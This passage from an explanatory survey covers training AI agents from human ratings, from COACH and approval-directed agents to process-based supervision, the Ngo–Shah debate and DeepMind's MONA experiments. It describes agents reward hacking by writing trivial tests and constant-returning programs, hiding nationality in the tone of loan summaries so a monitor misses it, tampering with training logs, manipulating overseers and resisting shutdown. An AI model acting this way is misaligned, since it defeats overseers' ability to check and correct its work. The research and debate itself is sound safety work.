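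Before the training, the researchers told each person that the dog was bad, alright or good at the task. In the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. People rated each step on a slider from −50, labelled as a mild electric shock, to 50, labelled as praise and treats. The first step of the third round was identical for everyone, but its average rating was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good.

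These ratings can't be a fixed reward for the step, since that would be the same in all three groups. MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people give something like the advantage, which compares an action's value with the value of what the agent would usually do. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 in the long run. If the agent nearly always takes the worst action, the middle action has an advantage of about +5 and the best has an advantage of about +10. Once the agent nearly always takes the best action, those advantages fall to about −5 and almost 0. A trainer who follows this pattern praises an improvement, stops praising it once it has become routine, and later punishes it if the agent could do better. Animal trainers use similar methods.

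The dog study fits this only roughly. An alright dog that takes its usual detour has an advantage of 0, but people punished it more than they punished the good dog for getting worse. The difference was not significant. People may have compared the dog partly with its own past and partly with a perfect dog.

If a rating is an estimate of the advantage, a designer can use it directly to change the agent's behaviour. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), does this with the rule

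Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ stands for the numbers that determine the agent's behaviour, and π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in situation s. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest, f is the person's rating, and α sets the size of the change. A positive rating makes the action more likely, and a negative one less likely. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for common actions being rated more often. The human trainer in COACH replaces the critic, a second learned component that supplies f in an ordinary actor-critic algorithm by estimating the advantage from rewards.

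If the ratings equal the true advantage on average, the basic rule leads to behaviour whose long-run return no small change would improve. The algorithm does not need to predict or add up future ratings, because the trainer's ratings already account for each action's later effects. She also has to update her ratings as the agent learns, because an action's advantage changes.

COACH also handles faint praise better than TAMER. The researchers rewarded a TAMER robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball. When it later stayed still correctly, they rewarded it only once, and it drove off. The single reward was less than TAMER had predicted, so it lowered its estimate of the value of staying. With COACH, any positive rating strengthens the action. A COACH robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, but its trainer was one of the researchers and knew how the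 algorithm worked. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even with advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges.

More recent work broadly supports the view that ratings shift. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined live ratings from 50 people who watched agents play three video games. The same person gave very different ratings to similar stretches of play, especially in the two games that required exploration. Ji and Chen think people reward an agent for trying things early on and expect results later. Inattention could produce similar variation, so this is weaker evidence than the dog study. They therefore compare only ratings given within the same five seconds, when the person's standard has probably not moved much. They also say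 that an earlier system, GUIDE, got good results by adding live ratings directly to the game's own reward, so treating ratings as rewards doesn't always fail.

### When an advantage passes for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, worked out the consequences of the mistake. They studied comparisons, in which a person sees two short stretches of behaviour and chooses the better one. Most algorithms assume that people choose the stretch with the higher total reward. If every step has a reward of −1, an agent that takes two steps towards its goal and an agent that takes two steps away both total −2. But most people would prefer the first stretch, because they can see that the second agent now has further to go.

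People who choose in this way judge each stretch by its regret, or how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. An algorithm designed on the assumption that they compare total rewards will learn the optimal advantage and use it as a reward. The optimal advantage compares an action with what a perfect agent would do, unlike the advantage in COACH. It is 0 for the best action in every situation and negative for all others.

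If the algorithm learns the optimal advantages exactly, treating them as rewards does no harm. The best total an agent can then collect from any situation onwards is 0, so adding the best future total to an action's advantage leaves it unchanged, whatever the value of γ. The agent even learns faster than it would from the true reward, because each action's advantage already shows whether it is the best one.

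However, comparisons don't show where zero is. In the corridor, where each step has a reward of −1, a forward step has an optimal advantage of 0 and a backward step has −2. If the algorithm learns 1.5 and −0.5 instead, all comparisons between stretches of equal length have the same result, because the extra 1.5 per step cancels. But a step back followed by a step forward now adds up to 1, so an agent that maximizes the sum of these numbers will pace back and forth forever. If the algorithm instead learns values below zero for every step, the agent will try to end the task as soon as it can, even in tasks where it should keep going.

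Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences in 90 tiny grid worlds. They compared agents that took the action with the highest learned score with agents that added the scores up. The two approaches performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and 73 of those differences were in the direction expected from the loops. The mistake was therefore usually harmless, but these worlds had at most ten cells, and larger worlds have many more loops. Showing the algorithm what happens after a task ends, with the reward fixed at 0, moved the learned scores closer to the right zero point but didn't fully correct them. The researchers add that the usual training of chatbots on human preferences avoids the problem because it treats each reply as a complete task with γ at 0.

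A designer could also try to change how raters judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) trained raters to judge by either total reward or regret, and the raters followed the instructions closely. On a new task, raters no longer followed one of the two ways of judging, possibly because they were tired. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings.

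### Counting the future twice

A person who rates a single action has usually already considered what will follow it. If the designer then adds up the ratings, later events are counted twice, once in the forecast behind each rating and again in the ratings of later steps. This double counting is why adding up Q favoured the safe route in the mathematical example. It is harmless with exact advantages, as Jia and colleagues proved and as the optimal advantage shows. But advantages are exact only if their zero point is right, and people who press "good" more readily than "bad" are unlikely to get it right.

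Adding up ratings also restores the incentive for multi-step reward hacking. An agent can gain by moving into situations where the rater is easy to please, for example by hiding a display where she would notice its mistakes. Keeping γ at 0 removes that incentive but limits what the agent can achieve. Knox and Stone point out that a short-sighted agent learns a way of behaving but not a goal. If someone blocks its usual route, it won't work out a new one, and it won't find a better route than its trainer knows.

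Old ratings can also mislead a reward model because people praise improvement. Suppose an agent that used to delete whole folders now deletes only one file it should have kept, and its trainer presses "good". A reward model trained on this rating without data on the agent's earlier behavior will score deleting the file as a good action. It would keep rewarding the deletion until someone supplied new ratings, even though the trainer would soon stop praising it.

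## Approving each action before its results are known

The people who trained Tetris programs and virtual dogs understood the task better than the learners did, at least at first. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed using ratings of single actions to control systems that might one day be as capable as the people rating them. His approval-directed agent, Arthur, predicts how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Hugh might take a few hours to rate an action on a scale from 0 to 1, but he doesn't have to rate every action, because Arthur can learn to predict his ratings from examples.

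A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever action it expects to bring about some outcome. In chess, it would play the strongest move it could find. Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think strongest, so if Hugh would mistake a winning sacrifice for a blunder, Arthur won't play it. A move has to look good to both of them, so Arthur plays only as well as the weaker of the two.

### Why approval might be safer than a goal

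Christiano's main argument is that designers' mistakes are less dangerous when an agent learns from approval than when it pursues a goal. Suppose Hugh feels apathetic and only glances at each proposal. An agent that learns from his ratings will do sloppy work, but it has no reason to hide this unless Hugh would also approve of hiding it, so somebody will probably notice. An agent that pursues a slightly wrong goal, however, gains by hiding the error from anyone who might correct it.

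The same reasoning applies to shutdown. A goal-directed agent may calculate that it would serve its users better by continuing to run, whereas an approval-directed agent shuts down if the overseer would rate shutting down highly, whatever it has calculated.

Judging single actions is also easier for the overseer. Hugh might be able to judge the next action in an afternoon, but he would have to become far wiser than anyone is today before he could judge a whole future, which might span billions of years. Christiano hopes developers can start with a simple agent and an ordinary overseer and improve both together, instead of having to specify the right goal at the start.

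In a later article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment, Christiano classes approval-directed agents as one kind of act-based agent, along with systems that do what the user would tell them to do and systems that learn what the user would prefer them to do in the short term. He thinks such agents can work with a crude understanding of people, since even a very crude one is enough to predict that users don't approve of actions that kill them. He describes a "massive crater" of good-enough interpretations around the right interpretation of human preferences. He thinks a system that starts with any of these will ask the user what to do and won't manipulate her, so it will eventually reach the right one.

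Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected that a system might generalise wrongly from human ratings. It could learn that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, get the quantity slightly wrong, and kill its users because that scores best. Christiano replied that this would be a comically bad prediction of what people approve of, and that what matters is how hard the error is to notice.

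Ryan Carey's objection in the same discussion is harder to answer because it doesn't require the agent to misunderstand people so badly. He points out that actions near the good ones may be fine if the agent samples from what people normally do, but an agent that searches for the highest rating will look elsewhere. Suppose the predicted rating is wildly too high for one action in a million. An agent that chooses among ten ordinary actions will encounter one of these about once in 100,000 decisions. An agent that searches through a billion actions will find about a thousand of them and choose one for its high rating. Lightman and colleagues saw a mild version of this with their outcome-trained reward model.

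A reader of the 2014 proposal imagined an extreme case in which a computer simulates Hugh, shows him every possible course of action and records his approval on a dial. Searching through them all would eventually turn up a description that brainwashes him. Christiano answered that this happens only if Hugh rates long sequences of actions as a whole, and that a search over single actions would just look for ones he approves of. Rating single actions narrows the problem, but a single action can also come with a persuasive description. Christiano accepts that even an unintelligent process will find actions Hugh misjudges if it searches far enough, and he would like Hugh to be smarter than the process that generates them.

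### What the overseer has to know

Christiano wrote that, to evaluate an AI system's action well enough to guide it, the overseer needs to know everything the system knows "and nothing more". In his example, an AI chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer needs to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the AI's evidence and the time it has to think, but she doesn't need to find out where it actually is.

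Suppose the diamond is in box B, but the AI's evidence makes box A 80% likely. An overseer with the same evidence prefers A, and so does the AI. If she has looked inside the boxes, she will rate B 1 and A 0. The AI doesn't know what she saw, so it still expects ratings of 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and her extra knowledge doesn't change its choice. But if she knows less than the AI and thinks B is 60% likely, the AI will predict that she prefers B and choose it, even though its own better evidence favors A.

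An overseer's extra knowledge can do harm if the overseer rates actions carelessly. In another of Christiano's examples, Arthur must decide whether to drive across a bridge. He thinks it has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, Arthur expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so he crosses. Hugh can prevent this by rating the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, because the detour adds only a little time. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour's is now about 0.999, so Arthur takes the detour. The ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake would be as well as which action is best, and Hugh can set them sensibly only if he has some idea of what Arthur is unsure about.

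### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

Approving actions is difficult when the overseer knows less than the agent. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A for its actions. B cares about a quantity U and rewards each action y with B(y), its estimate of U(y). If the estimate is efficient relative to A, meaning that A cannot tell whether it is too high or too low, A does best by trying to achieve what B wants. If A can tell, it can earn more by choosing actions that B overrates.

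An overseer can fail to judge an agent's action correctly even when she is smarter than the agent. Christiano's original example was an agent that should produce original art. The agent can easily copy an obscure picture it has seen, and an overseer who hasn't seen the picture may never discover the source. In a more serious case, an agent defends a computer network against attackers. The overseer may see every bit that passes through a connection and still not know what the bits do.

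One proposed remedy is to let the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its action. She could then use all the information the agent has, but she would need to understand how its mind works. *Informed oversight* notes that a method without this requirement would be better. It also mentions rewarding the agent for choosing its action in a provably random way, which seems to help only with a narrow class of problems.

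Christiano also considered having the agent explain itself. It would choose an action together with an explanation, and its reward would be the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out a problem with cases where a good explanation lowers the rating. Suppose an agent can copy an excellent story or write a mediocre one itself:

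| What the agent submits | Overseer's rating | Informativeness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied story, source left out | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Copied story, source named | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Its own story, honestly explained | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

The agent copies the story and leaves out the source. If the developer doubles the weight on informativeness, the sums become 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9, and the agent writes its own story. But an agent that earns most of its reward by explaining will also favour actions that are easy to explain over actions that are good. The developer also needs a measure of informativeness that accounts for what the explanation omits, which is hard to create without knowing that the source exists.

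### Actions that work for reasons nobody can state

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested to Christiano in an online exchange that an overseer could refuse any action she doesn't understand. The agent would at first be no better than its overseer, but developers could strengthen the overseer later.

Christiano replied with the example of an action that reliably has good results for reasons that are very hard to find. He thinks much of human intelligence may depend on regularities of this kind. If the overseer approves only what she understands, the agent cannot take the action. Whenever someone works out the reason for such an action, the agent will already have found more sophisticated ones that nobody understands yet. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he describes an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it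 with an argument about physics that people can't follow. They can build it and see what happens, or refuse and permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do for them.

Wei Dai then asked why the overseer, if given access to the agent's past training data, couldn't check it herself. If the data showed that the action had worked before, she could approve it without knowing why it worked. Christiano agreed that she could look for patterns in the data but saw no guarantee that she would find all the ones the agent had learned. The agent learns them through many small adjustments to a neural network, while she has to search for them deliberately.

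He also doubted that "only accept actions we understand" is a clear rule. Any real action has many consequences the overseer understands and many she doesn't, and she can't rule out consequences she hasn't thought of.

Wei Dai suggested that the evaluator might ask how much she would approve of the action if she had thought of it herself. She would sometimes approve an action with bad consequences she hadn't foreseen, but she makes the same mistake when she acts on her own ideas. Dai also noted that the suggestion might be flawed, because an agent's proposals, unlike her own ideas, may come from a process that selects them for having consequences she can't foresee.

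The agent does not have to intend this. In another part of the discussion, Wei Dai described an agent whose thoughts about some unrelated topic happen to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. Training then strengthens those thoughts because they raise the agent's ratings. An overseer who inspects the agent's mind for a plan to deceive her will not find one, because the exploit came from the training process.

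Wei Dai's simple rule therefore has a larger downside than it seems to, and it doesn't fully protect an overseer who wrongly thinks she understands an action. Christiano's reply doesn't refute one advantage of the rule, which is that an overseer who refuses a good action can change her mind later, while she can't always undo a disastrous action she has approved.

### Keeping real results out of the training signal

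Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought developed a related idea, which they call supervising process instead of outcomes. The developer breaks a long task into short pieces that make sense on their own and collects human demonstrations or feedback for each piece. For example, a developer could train a search engine on users' ratings of its results. The developer could also write down questions for judging a result, such as whether the author is an expert in the field, and train a separate component to answer each one.

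Stuhlmüller and Byun hope that such systems might even keep their components' roles clear on their own. If someone proposed a change that improved the overall score but made a component's role unclear, another part of the system would reject it. One commenter asked why the people running the system would include this safeguard when they would be under strong pressure to optimise for the final score. The history that Stuhlmüller and Byun give supports this objection. Vision and language programs began with separate, understandable parts, but systems trained as a whole worked much better and replaced them.

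Holden Karnofsky's version doesn't require understandable parts. Karnofsky, in his comments on the Alignment Forum, describes raters who compare the step an AI took with other steps it could have taken and judge how good each seems, "without knowing how they will turn out". The AI may have plenty of opportunity to do harm, but no harmful result ever strengthens the behaviour that caused it. After a long correspondence with Karnofsky, Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* (2023), set out the conditions that he thinks make this work:

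- The AI thinks in a closed environment, where it cannot send data out or talk to people. It may use a stored copy of the internet.
- When it wants something done outside, it proposes a step. This can be advice to a person, or an exact action that a simple script could carry out, such as sending a particular email.
- At a small fraction of these proposals, people freeze the system and judge how reasonable the step looks before anyone carries it out. Their judgements are the only training signal.
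- Each judgement changes only the behaviour that produced this one proposal. Training treats everything up to the end of the previous step as fixed.

If an AI thinks for five hours in a way that nobody can follow and then proposes an email, this still counts as one step, as long as the AI had no contact with the outside world during those hours. Byrnes had asked Karnofsky whether an hour of thinking on a couch is one step or thousands. Under these conditions it is one, because the step ends where a person can judge it. Between audits, the AI may send emails and run commands without asking anyone.

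The conditions are meant to stop training from rewarding unnoticed manipulation. Suppose an AI does something slightly manipulative, such as gaining a little influence it shouldn't have, and its work goes better. If nobody notices, training rewards the whole sequence, and over time the AI does such things more often and more skilfully. If no training signal depends on real-world results, the AI gets no reward when a manipulation succeeds there. Byrnes agrees that the method solves this problem. Farquhar and colleagues later tested much the same idea experimentally, under the name MONA.

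The AI still learns to impress its auditors. Byrnes expects its proposals to come with explanations that gradually turn into subtle manipulation, or even false claims where the auditors can't check. He accepts Karnofsky's view that overselling a proposal is much less dangerous than learning to escape human control. That seems right about the incentive itself, but once the AI is no longer under audit, it will still send an email that an auditor wrongly approves, and that email can do any amount of damage.

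Byrnes worries more about what the AI comes to want. The auditors' beliefs about the future are related to the actual future, so an AI that thinks about long-term consequences will be better at predicting its ratings. It may come to care about those consequences for their own sake. Training would remove this tendency if it ever lowered the next rating, but normally it raises the rating. The AI could therefore behave well throughout training and then, in a new situation, act on goals that no longer match what the auditors want. Byrnes calls this a massive unsolved problem. Karnofsky thinks it is noticeably less likely when training never rewards the pursuit of unintended outcomes, but neither has conclusive evidence.

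### What the agent would be unable to do

Byrnes also thinks the method may make an advanced AI nearly useless. He asks readers to imagine an employee who believes, each time she writes an email, that the world will end just before she presses Send and that her boss will then judge the email at the gates of heaven. Even a lazy employee knows that there will be a meeting next week, but this one cares whether anyone reads her emails only to the extent that her boss would take this into account.

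Such an agent moves a project forward only if the auditor can recognise the steps that do so. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking the bolt supplier what temperature the factory uses to temper its steel. This might be an excellent question, but to reward it properly, the auditor must distinguish it from perhaps a million similar proposals that would achieve nothing. Byrnes thinks the auditor might have to redo much of the project to learn enough to do this. A thorough written record would help, and the AI could get approval for keeping one because an auditor can see that good notes are useful. However, she wouldn't necessarily notice what the notes leave out.

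Steps that gather information are even harder to evaluate. An AI working on laser sensors for cars might say it is unsure about a safety standard and ask to buy a copy for $225. It may already know the answer, but the auditor cannot see what the AI is unsure about. She can reward only requests that look as if they would clear up someone's confusion, so the AI has no incentive to find out what it needs to know.

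Finally, the agent would avoid good actions, like Move 37, whose reasons nobody can follow. Byrnes expects careful audits with AI assistance to reduce this loss but not eliminate it.

These predictions are about future systems that plan ahead with a model of the world and learn mainly by reinforcement. Byrnes tells readers who expect a different kind of system to form their own opinion, and he thinks that with current AI, approving each action might not reduce capability and might even improve it. But the example of the bolts seems to apply to any agent on a long project, because the auditor lacks background knowledge however the agent works inside.

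### Ngo's case against short-sighted training

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that training of this kind has a major drawback and that nobody has demonstrated its benefit. A short-sighted agent gets no reward for later events, so the supervisor must predict every mechanism that she wants it to use. To do that, she must be more intelligent than the agent, perhaps by a wide margin. AlphaGo's designers only had to program the rules for winning, and Ngo thinks the project would have taken years or decades longer if they had first needed to understand the merits of each move. It is also easier to judge a speech after seeing the audience react, and a business idea after someone has tried it.

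He then asks what the developer gets in return. The agent doesn't necessarily stop planning. If the ratings equal the true action values Q, an agent has to work out the long-term consequences of its actions to predict them, just as it would in ordinary training. Ngo adds that any set of ratings can be turned into an ordinary reward. Let M(s, a) be the rating for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. Then the reward is

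R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The subtraction removes the part of the rating that anticipates the future, so adding up the rewards doesn't count the future twice. For example, take γ = 1, a first action rated 0.8 and a best second action rated 0.9, after which the task ends. The rewards are −0.1 and 0.9, and their sum is 0.8, the original rating. A far-sighted agent that maximises R therefore chooses the same actions as a short-sighted agent that maximises M.

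This works only if the agent cannot interfere with training, as Ngo acknowledges. Suppose another first action alters the log so that the next reward is recorded as 2, whatever happens. The supervisor rates this action 0.1, and the best action after it is rated 0.3. The first action's reward is then 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, but the recorded total is 1.8. The far-sighted agent now prefers to alter the log, while the short-sighted agent does not, because it compares only 0.1 with 0.8.

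Ngo doubts that this difference matters much. He thinks that, with basic precautions, an agent is very unlikely to discover by accident how to rewrite its training code. He argues that an agent that does rewrite it must already have had that goal, so the developer's main task is to keep the goal from forming. His argument is more convincing for training code than for lesser kinds of interference. A programming agent that can edit files may weaken a test by accident and benefit without knowing anything about its training.

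His central argument is that an agent could manipulate its supervisor through her own predictions. For example, an agent might write a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, with no single paragraph long enough to manipulate anyone, and plan to include propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict how the book will continue. If she predicts the propaganda in enough detail, it influences her, and she rates the first paragraph slightly higher.

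She might try to predict only that the book will contain propaganda, without working out what it says. But then she can't tell whether the propaganda would help the book sell. Ngo argues that if her forecasts are too vague to reproduce the propaganda, they are also too vague to judge other plans that depend on details. For example, when an agent makes nuts and bolts months before they go into a rocket, the supervisor has to know that they are the right ones. He thinks engineering generally depends on exact details even more than persuasion does.

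The rocket example supports Ngo's argument less than the novel example does. A supervisor can judge the rocket's design when the agent proposes it, then check the bolts against the complete design. She needs a good record of the plan so far, but she doesn't need to imagine every step the agent might take later. Ngo's argument does apply when an early step makes sense only in light of something the agent hasn't yet shown anyone.

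### Replies to Ngo

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agrees that short-sighted training doesn't produce short-sighted thinking, but he defends the training because of how it handles small errors. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score highest. He thinks a small mistake in approval rarely will, since a person has to look at the catastrophic action and approve of it. He cites an agent that learned to drive a racing boat in circles because this scored points, which a human rater wouldn't have approved of. Shah also points out that somebody always has to predict the distant future, because no developer can wait a hundred years to reward an action.

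Ngo answered with the example of an agent that picks berries. If a supervisor approves of actions because she expects them to produce more berries, the agent will learn to acquire power and resources whenever these lead to more berries, just as it would if it were rewarded for each berry. Shah said the supervisor would disapprove once she saw the agent trying to take over the world. Ngo replied that she could also give a negative reward for this, if she could notice it equally well. In the end, both thought they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action other than by estimating its consequences. Shah expects that they can if the supervisor is more intelligent than the agent. Methods such as iterated amplification try to achieve this by giving the supervisor AI assistance.

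Alex Turner objected to drawing safety conclusions from the formula. It can describe any way of choosing actions, even choosing at random, as the pursuit of some reward, and a random agent doesn't seek power. How someone arrives at the ratings matters more than whether the ratings fit a formula.

Abram Demski made this point more specific by comparing two ways of rating actions, both with the discount factor γ set to 0. If the supervisor rates each action by whether she expects it to produce berries, the agent gets no approval for building something that would help it fool her later, which removes the incentive to do so. If the ratings instead come from a program that predicts how much approval the agent will collect in total, building such a thing scores well, even though each step is still trained only on its own rating.

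Ngo's formula shows that γ = 0 guarantees nothing by itself and that an agent trained this way can make long-term plans. It doesn't show that a human supervisor's ratings would reward dangerous plans, because the ratings are an input to it. If she rates sabotage at 0.1, the equivalent reward discourages sabotage too. The developer still needs her forecasts to calculate that reward, so the formula doesn't remove the difficulty of making them.

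Shah's defence is a claim about how people make mistakes. It is plausible for actions that anyone would recognise as terrible, but weaker for an action like the unfamiliar stream of bits, which the supervisor can see in full but barely understands. Ngo's point about cost also remains valid. An overseer much more capable than the agent would resolve most of his objections, but nobody in the debate showed how to provide one.

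The two sides also discussed a compromise that Ngo calls semi-myopia, in which training stays short-sighted but the supervisor rates each action in hindsight, once the agent has finished. She no longer has to predict each action's results, but if the agent's first ten actions mislead her about the situation at the eleventh, she will rate all ten highly and so reinforce them. Shah conceded that a developer who fears manipulation over a certain number of actions shouldn't let the agent take that many before someone evaluates it.

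## The MONA experiments: short-sighted training with a far-sighted rater

Ngo and Shah had no experiments to support their argument in 2020. Farquhar, Shah and five colleagues at Google DeepMind presented three experiments at ICML in 2025. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), trains each step only on the reward for that step, but part of this reward is a rater's forecast of how much the step will help later.

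In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the agent a multi-step trick and MONA did not, although both methods used the same ratings. Those ratings came from language models or a computed score rather than from people, so we can learn about the training rule from these results, but little about how well people would forecast.

### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the action at step t on the return G(t), which includes every later reward. MONA trains the same action on just two terms:

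r_I(t) + r_A(t)

The instantaneous reward r_I is what the task pays immediately, which is often nothing until the end, and r_A is the rater's approval.

To apply this to a language model, Farquhar and colleagues let the agent finish the task, cut the trajectory into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on every step as if it were a complete task. The training algorithm stays the same.

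The approval can come from a person's scores, a model trained on such scores, a fixed formula, or even a research project that takes weeks, since training can wait for it. But it should not depend on what happened after the agent acted. This excludes labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which come from finishing a solution many times and checking the answers.

An agent trained this way can do better than the rater could herself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval is exactly the future reward that an expert would earn from the next situation, the agent will do at least as well as the expert. Suppose a driver always takes the main road, which reaches the next junction in 5 minutes, and her usual route home from there takes another 20. A side street reaches a different junction in 8 minutes, and her usual route from there takes 12. An agent that adds these times gets 25 minutes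 for the main road and 20 for the side street, so it chooses the side street, while an agent that imitated her would stay on the main road. If the approval is instead based on the best possible driver, the agent finds the best route.

Both proofs assume exact forecasts and measure performance by the recorded reward, which may be the wrong one. They do show that an agent trained one step at a time can perform well over a long task if the forecasts are good enough.

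### What the agent has reason to control

The argument for safety uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get more reward by setting that variable directly. To find these incentives, one looks for a path of arrows from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward that counts in training.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects all later situations, and each situation affects a reward that counts for the agent. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later situations and rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the situation its action directly produces, the instantaneous reward and the approval for that step. Its action still influences later situations, but these no longer affect any reward that counts for the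 agent. It therefore gains nothing by tampering with a later measurement, even if it knows how.

The agent is still rewarded for the rater's approval, so it still has an incentive to mislead the rater about its current action. The rater is also the obvious one to mislead, because approval is now the agent's main source of reward for planning ahead.

The theorem is also about incentives, which don't fully determine what a model does. One network takes all the steps, so training on one step can change its behaviour at another. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model could also pursue multi-step tricks because of a "character" it acquired elsewhere in training.

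### Tests that almost any program would pass

The first experiment imitates a project in which nobody can check the finished work directly, so the developer relies on the agent to do part of the checking. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, reads a short programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the output that a correct program should give, and then writes the program. Another Gemini model rates the tests for validity and correctness. The program's reward is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The reward for the tests has a tenth the weight of the reward for the program.

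The rater's instructions don't mention whether the tests cover the whole problem. Suppose a broad set of tests gets a rating of 0.9 and the program then passes 80% of them, whereas ten copies of one easy test get 0.8 and the program passes them all:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad set | 0.09 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Ten copies of an easy test | 0.08 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

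Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the sum and favours the copies. MONA compares only 0.09 with 0.08 when it trains the agent to write tests, so it favours the broad set.

The researchers trained agents on 649 problems, ten times with each method, and kept 500 problems for evaluation. The model was already good at such problems, so they instructed it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. After 300 to 400 training updates, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. The ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty text for a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences.

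By about 500 updates, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. Asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always return the same value. The MONA agent sorted the list. It earned less recorded reward than the ordinary agent but did better on separate tests that neither agent had written. Both agents tried cheating during training, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

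The ordinary agent also received feedback on each step, but this process supervision didn't protect it. Training credited the tests with the reward for the program as well, and that reward outweighed the tests' own rating. David Lindner, one of the paper's lead researchers, said in a 2025 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan that "process supervision" now typically means this arrangement, in which the developer rewards single steps but still adds up the rewards.

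It is less clear why the MONA agent wrote good tests. The rater's instructions give full marks to any valid and correct test, so ten copies of an easy test should score perfectly, while the agent is more likely to make a mistake in a harder one. A rater that followed these instructions strictly might therefore have pushed even the MONA agent towards easy tests. When Filan raised this problem, Lindner answered that the Gemini rater probably favoured comprehensive tests despite its instructions, and that this was probably the main reason the agent wrote good ones. The team didn't try a rater that scored only correctness. Lindner considers the biased rater a fair model of a person who can't judge tests well but finds ten identical ones odd. That seems reasonable, but it means MONA needs a rater who at least slightly prefers the better first step.

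### Nationality hidden in the tone of a summary

The loan experiment is about reasoning that the rater cannot read. The researchers generated loan applications and marked each one "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded her expenses. They reversed 30% of these labels at random and assigned nationalities to match the final labels. Cash flow therefore predicts the final label 70% of the time and nationality always predicts it, although the researchers want the agent to ignore nationality.

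The agent first summarises the application and then decides from the summary alone. A monitor, also a Gemini model, reads everything the agent writes in the first step and subtracts up to 1 if the text mentions or hints at nationality. A decision that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and any other decision gets −1.

Without using nationality, an agent can average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. The MONA agent reached roughly this limit. The ordinary agent exceeded it, so the summaries must have carried information about nationality. The monitor detected almost nothing, with an average penalty below 0.002 for both agents.

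To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The ordinary agent seems to have used the tone of the summary as a code for nationality. In one example, a teacher earns $61,468 a year, spends $61,113 and wants to borrow $5,000. If she is Welsh, the summary describes her debt-to-income ratio as very low, but if she is English, it warns that she has very little disposable income.

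The ordinary agent appears to have learned the code in two stages. The researchers gave its summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared the copy's decisions with the agent's. At first the copy did nearly as well, so the slanted summaries would have swayed even an untrained reader. Later the agent did much better than the copy, because it had learned to read its own hints. The first stage needs little coordination between steps, and Farquhar and colleagues describe it as closer to a single-step hack.

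In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent would have received more reward for mentioning nationality openly. The agent still didn't mention nationality openly and encoded it in the summary instead. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training, so it rarely tried the higher-reward approach.

Here the model hid its reasoning without a penalty, which complicates the usual explanation that penalties teach models to hide their reasoning. Developers who avoid grading a model's reasoning remove one cause of the problem, but a model that habitually leaves something unmentioned can still learn to use it silently if later rewards depend on it.

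The loan experiment tests short-sighted training better than it tests approval. Since the monitor hardly ever objected, the MONA agent got almost no guidance on how to write its summaries. The summaries stayed useful anyway, probably because each application has only five to ten relevant facts and the agent could repeat them all, as Lindner told Filan. In a task where the model doesn't prepare well by default, the rater would have to give much more guidance.

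Filan also wondered why the MONA agent hadn't learned to exploit accidental traces of nationality, since the reward for its decisions would have encouraged this. Lindner suspected that the training was too weak and that stronger training might still lead to it. This kind of accident is more likely when the agent needs only one piece of information, such as whether someone is Welsh or English.

### Blocking the camera

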